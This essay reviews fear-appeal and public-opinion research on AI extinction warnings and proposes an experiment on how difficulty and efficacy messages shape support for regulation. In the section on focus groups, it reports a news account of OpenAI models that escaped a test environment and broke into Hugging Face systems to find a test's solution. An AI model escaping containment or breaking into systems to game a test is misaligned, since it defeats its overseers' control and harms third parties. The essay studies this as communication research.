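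Worries about frightening people go back at least to 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach studied reactions to alarming messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions they identified: people avoided thinking about the subject, became hostile to whoever delivered the warning, or forgot the message and played down the threat.

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, allows for both outcomes. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore it. If it seems large, they ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their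 fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that this can mean avoiding the subject, minimising the threat or rejecting the message.

Witte's theory predicts that telling people no method of controlling AI exists will make them feel hopeless only if they can't think of any other remedy that would help. That message is about what engineers can do, whereas voters are considering whether to support a law, a research budget or a pause. MIRI, for example, is very pessimistic about the technical problem but thinks a policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

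### What decades of fear appeals found

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act. Most compare people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. Researchers combine the results using d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If half of the comparison group supports something and opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.1 means that about 54% of the other group supports it.

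Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29. They also distinguished two versions of the claim that a fear appeal needs to assure people that they can take the recommended action and that it will work. In the strong version, an appeal without this assurance backfires. In the weak version, it is only less effective. Their results supported the weak version, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

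They also tested predictions from terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues use to argue that people will dismiss talk of extinction. Of the 248 samples, 89 came from studies whose messages mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will help in some circumstances and hurt in others, but none of these predictions held up. This weakens the psychological case against extinction warnings, although a warning that smoking kills is very different from a warning that everyone will die.

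Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what messages tell people about the remedy. They combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. The last column of the table converts their results into percentage points, assuming that half of the comparison group complied.

| What the message told people about the recommended action | d | Approximate gain from 50% |
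|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.35 | 14 points |
| Nothing | 0.18 | 7 points |
| It may not work | 0.23 | 9 points |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled a message's effect. Messages saying that it may not work were not significantly more or less effective than those that left the subject out, and they still had a positive effect overall. This finding counts against the prediction of hopelessness, but it rests on only 17 comparisons, and the doubts were often mild. One message warned that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom. Few readers would conclude from this that nothing can be done, because they have other ways to protect themselves.

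Most of this research is also only distantly related to AI policy. About 80% of the messages were about health, where people can often protect themselves by getting a vaccine or quitting smoking, whereas no voter can regulate AI alone. The average effect size (d) was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment and society, the category closest to AI. An effect of 0.06 would raise support from 50% to about 52%.

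Small effects are common in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to stress gains or losses and how effective to make a remedy sound. It finds that none of these choices reliably makes a message much more persuasive. Even the best description of how hard alignment is would probably not shift opinion by 20 points.

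### Fear and dread about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI safety than smoking is, because individuals can't solve it alone and many people already feel hopeless about it. In a British study of 418 people, those who were more fearful tended to support climate policies more, while those who felt dread tended to support them less. This is what Witte's theory would predict if dread is fear without a remedy. But the researchers measured these emotions rather than inducing them, so the study can't show whether dread reduces support or whether people who already think the policies are useless feel more dread.

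Making a message more emotional doesn't reliably help either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or a letter from an imaginary person in the future, who in some versions was the reader's own child. People who read the letters didn't consistently support climate policies more than those who read the report, and they weren't more willing to donate to a reforestation charity. The study had no group that read nothing, so the report and the letters could all have raised support equally. It also didn't test hopelessness, and the experiments on technical fixes for climate change have had conflicting results on whether hope makes people less willing to act.

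### How the public reacts to warnings about AI

The largest experiments on extinction warnings are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Across the three, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits, or saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ more in content than in tone.

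The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people thought more likely throughout. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing harms. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but their article focuses on how people see the risks and leaves open whether the added worry increased demand for action.

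Another American survey experiment, from May 2024, did report effects on support for regulation. People read either a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits or risks of AI, or only a short definition of AI. The article about risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits made people more favourable to AI but didn't significantly lower their support for regulation.

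That increase may be slightly unreliable. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which left 877 readers of the article about risks and 1,330 people in the comparison group. If impatient people care less about regulation, removing them only from the group that read the article would make it look more persuasive than it was. The article also covered jobs, surveillance and schooling, and it wasn't a warning that nobody can control AI.

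Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* comes closest to testing fearful messages with and without a remedy. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read an article about catastrophic risks from AI, one read a more hopeful article that described the same risks and promising work to reduce them, one read a mixture of the two, and one was a control group.

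All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. An automated summary below Johanna's post nevertheless says that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more, so hope may or may not have a worthwhile advantage over fear.

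The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. It also raised the share of people who called the existential risk extremely high from 2% in the control group to 9%. But people found it less credible, which partly offset its effect on how risky they thought AI was. This gives some support to the prediction that people would react with disbelief.

Johanna also found that people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and that this partly explained why the hopeful article did well. This fits Witte's theory, but the study did not randomly assign people to believe that regulation works, so those who already favoured it may have been more inclined to think it works. Johanna warns readers to be cautious about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

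Smaller studies have found similar results, but these are easier to misread. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no control group, and asking people how a text changed their minds encourages them to say it did. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

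One of Wilson's texts says, in effect, that the problem is hard. It explains that AI systems take their goals literally, and that it will be very hard to foresee every safeguard they need. Its readers reported the smallest average increase in support for regulation, and readers of a story about people gradually losing control reported the largest. With 25 readers for each text, these differences could easily be due to chance. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* provides better evidence that stories work well. Its 1,794 participants read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and those about identifiable victims raised it more than those about statistics.

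### What people find compelling and what changes their minds

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues seems to contradict these results, because messages about extinction ranked last. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Fifteen times, each person chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.

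This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for regulation by 10 points and one about extinction would raise it by 4. People might choose the jobs message almost every time, which would put the extinction message last even though it also raised support. The ranking would look the same if the extinction message lowered support by 4 points. To tell these cases apart, the team would have needed to measure support for regulation and include a group that saw no message.

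A theme's score also depends on how well its three messages were written. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The team's focus groups also complicate its advice, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Worry about jobs may therefore need an efficacy message (a statement that some available action would help) as much as worry about extinction does.

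### A warning to a willing audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard MIRI's full argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same short survey before and after the event.

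Before the event, the median answer put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster at 40–60%, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median answer was 60–80%. The average estimate rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. (The experts in Field's survey also changed little after reading a short text.)

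Respondents showed no sign of hopelessness. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, an increase of about 11 people. But someone can call a problem a priority and still doubt that anything will solve it, and the survey didn't measure support for particular policies.

The respondents had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed with the statement before Soares spoke. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the talk's effect. Some who stayed may have felt they should agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

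### Company heads, a real incident and small groups

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals were fairly convinced by warnings in the first script from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but conservatives were not.

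Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into part of the platform's working systems to look for the solution to a test OpenAI had set them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and called the incident "unprecedented".

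Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Afterward, both conservatives and liberals found future dangers more plausible. This suggests that disbelief had been a bigger obstacle than hopelessness, and that an account of a real event can overcome it better than a warning from a famous person. It also counts against the idea that people respond only to harms close to their own lives, since few participants can have had any personal connection with Hugging Face.

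Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported specific rules such as Department of Energy testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to these measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, because companies might ignore them or the government might enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China. In Witte's terms, these people accepted the threat but doubted the response.

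Small groups are good for this kind of discovery. A poll that asks whether people support regulation won't reveal that some supporters expect companies to ignore it, but a conversation can. Groups can also show which words confuse people and which comparisons they reach for. (In the second round, participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.)

Engagious's results can't show how many Americans think the same way as the participants, or exactly what changed the participants' minds. Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more willing to listen. Even if each round had included 20 randomly chosen conservatives, a comparison between rounds could have reliably detected only a change of about 44 percentage points or more in the share convinced.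 A larger experiment could tell some people about the company heads' warnings and others about the incident, and keep everything else the same.

### Three messages that these studies mix

Warnings about AI often combine three claims that could have quite different effects:

| Claim | Remedy that it makes more attractive | Evidence from the public |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is great | Almost any precaution | Several experiments, usually showing more concern and sometimes more support for regulation |
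| No reliable method of control exists yet | Research, and more time for it | Only as part of longer messages, such as Soares's talk and one of Wilson's texts |
| No method can ever exist | A permanent ban | Apparently none |

The claim that AI is dangerous doesn't imply that making it safe is technically hard. An aircraft full of passengers is dangerous if it crashes, but engineers know how to keep it in the air. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of danger and of failed containment, yet listeners could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should just have built a better test environment. If hearing about it makes them want tighter rules, that doesn't show how they would react to hearing that no known environment can reliably hold a much more capable system.

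The second claim is a reason to fund research, and the third is a reason not to. A study whose wording blurred the two might therefore find no change in support for research, even if each claim had a large effect alone.

### An experiment to settle the question

The missing experiment would vary the difficulty message and the efficacy message separately. Everyone would first read the same paragraph about the dangers of very capable AI. A random half would then read:

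> Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people would do what people want, or that people could stop them if they did not.

Half of each group, again chosen at random, would also read:

> Governments could reduce this danger by paying for more research on controlling AI, requiring independent safety tests before companies release powerful systems, or pausing the development of more powerful ones.

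The other participants would read neutral text of the same length, to keep reading times similar. The efficacy message has to mention all three remedies, because praising only one would promote that remedy over the others. All participants would then say whether they supported more public money for safety research, compulsory safety tests and a pause.

Suppose that the four groups support a pause as follows:

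| | No efficacy message | Efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty message | 50% | 55% |
| Difficulty message | 45% | 60% |

In this invented example, the difficulty message lowers support by 5 points among people who hear of no remedy and raises it by 5 points among those who hear of one. The average effect is zero, so researchers who ignored the efficacy message would wrongly conclude that telling people about the difficulty makes no difference.

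Detecting a 5-point difference takes a large sample. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does, which gives the values 1.96 and 0.84 below. If support is about 50%, the number of people needed in each group is

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

or about 6,300 for the four groups. Two further groups could read that some researchers think no complete method can ever exist, with and without the efficacy message, which would bring the total to about 9,400. That is fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. But if the true effect is as small as the average for fear appeals about the environment and society, around 2.4 points, each group would need about 6,800 people.

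The wording of the three policy questions also matters. In polling by the AI Policy Institute, support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the questions framed it. A message has little room to raise support for a policy that nearly everyone already supports. The questions should therefore mention a real drawback, such as higher taxes or slower medical progress, so that about half of the people who see neither message support the policy.

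Researchers should also measure why people answer as they do. They could ask whether participants found the text believable, whether they think scientists can already control very capable AI, and whether they think anything people do will make a difference. Support could fall because people believed the text and lost hope or because they thought it was nonsense, and these questions would help distinguish the two. Giving participants the chance to write to a politician would show whether they would do more than answer a survey, and a second survey a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

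### Accuracy comes first

Campaigners couldn't learn from such an experiment whether their claims are true. If saying that no method can ever exist won the most support for a pause, they still shouldn't present that claim as established, because the theorems behind it rule out only a universal checker. If hearing that no reliable method exists yet made people less supportive, companies and governments should still tell them, because voters can't choose sensibly how much risk to accept if officials hide the main reason for it.

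Accuracy also has practical advantages. Johanna's fearful article lost some of its effect because readers found it less credible, and people who later discover that a campaign misled them may distrust its next warning. For example, an honest account of the Hugging Face incident would include the fact that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. This detail makes the story a little less frightening, but opponents would be sure to bring it up.

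The same standard applies to hopeful messages. Engagious's participants liked the idea of a law requiring a kill switch, and a campaign could easily let them think the switch would work on any AI system. An accurate message would say that companies should have to build and test one, but that nobody can yet guarantee it would stop a system far more capable than today's.
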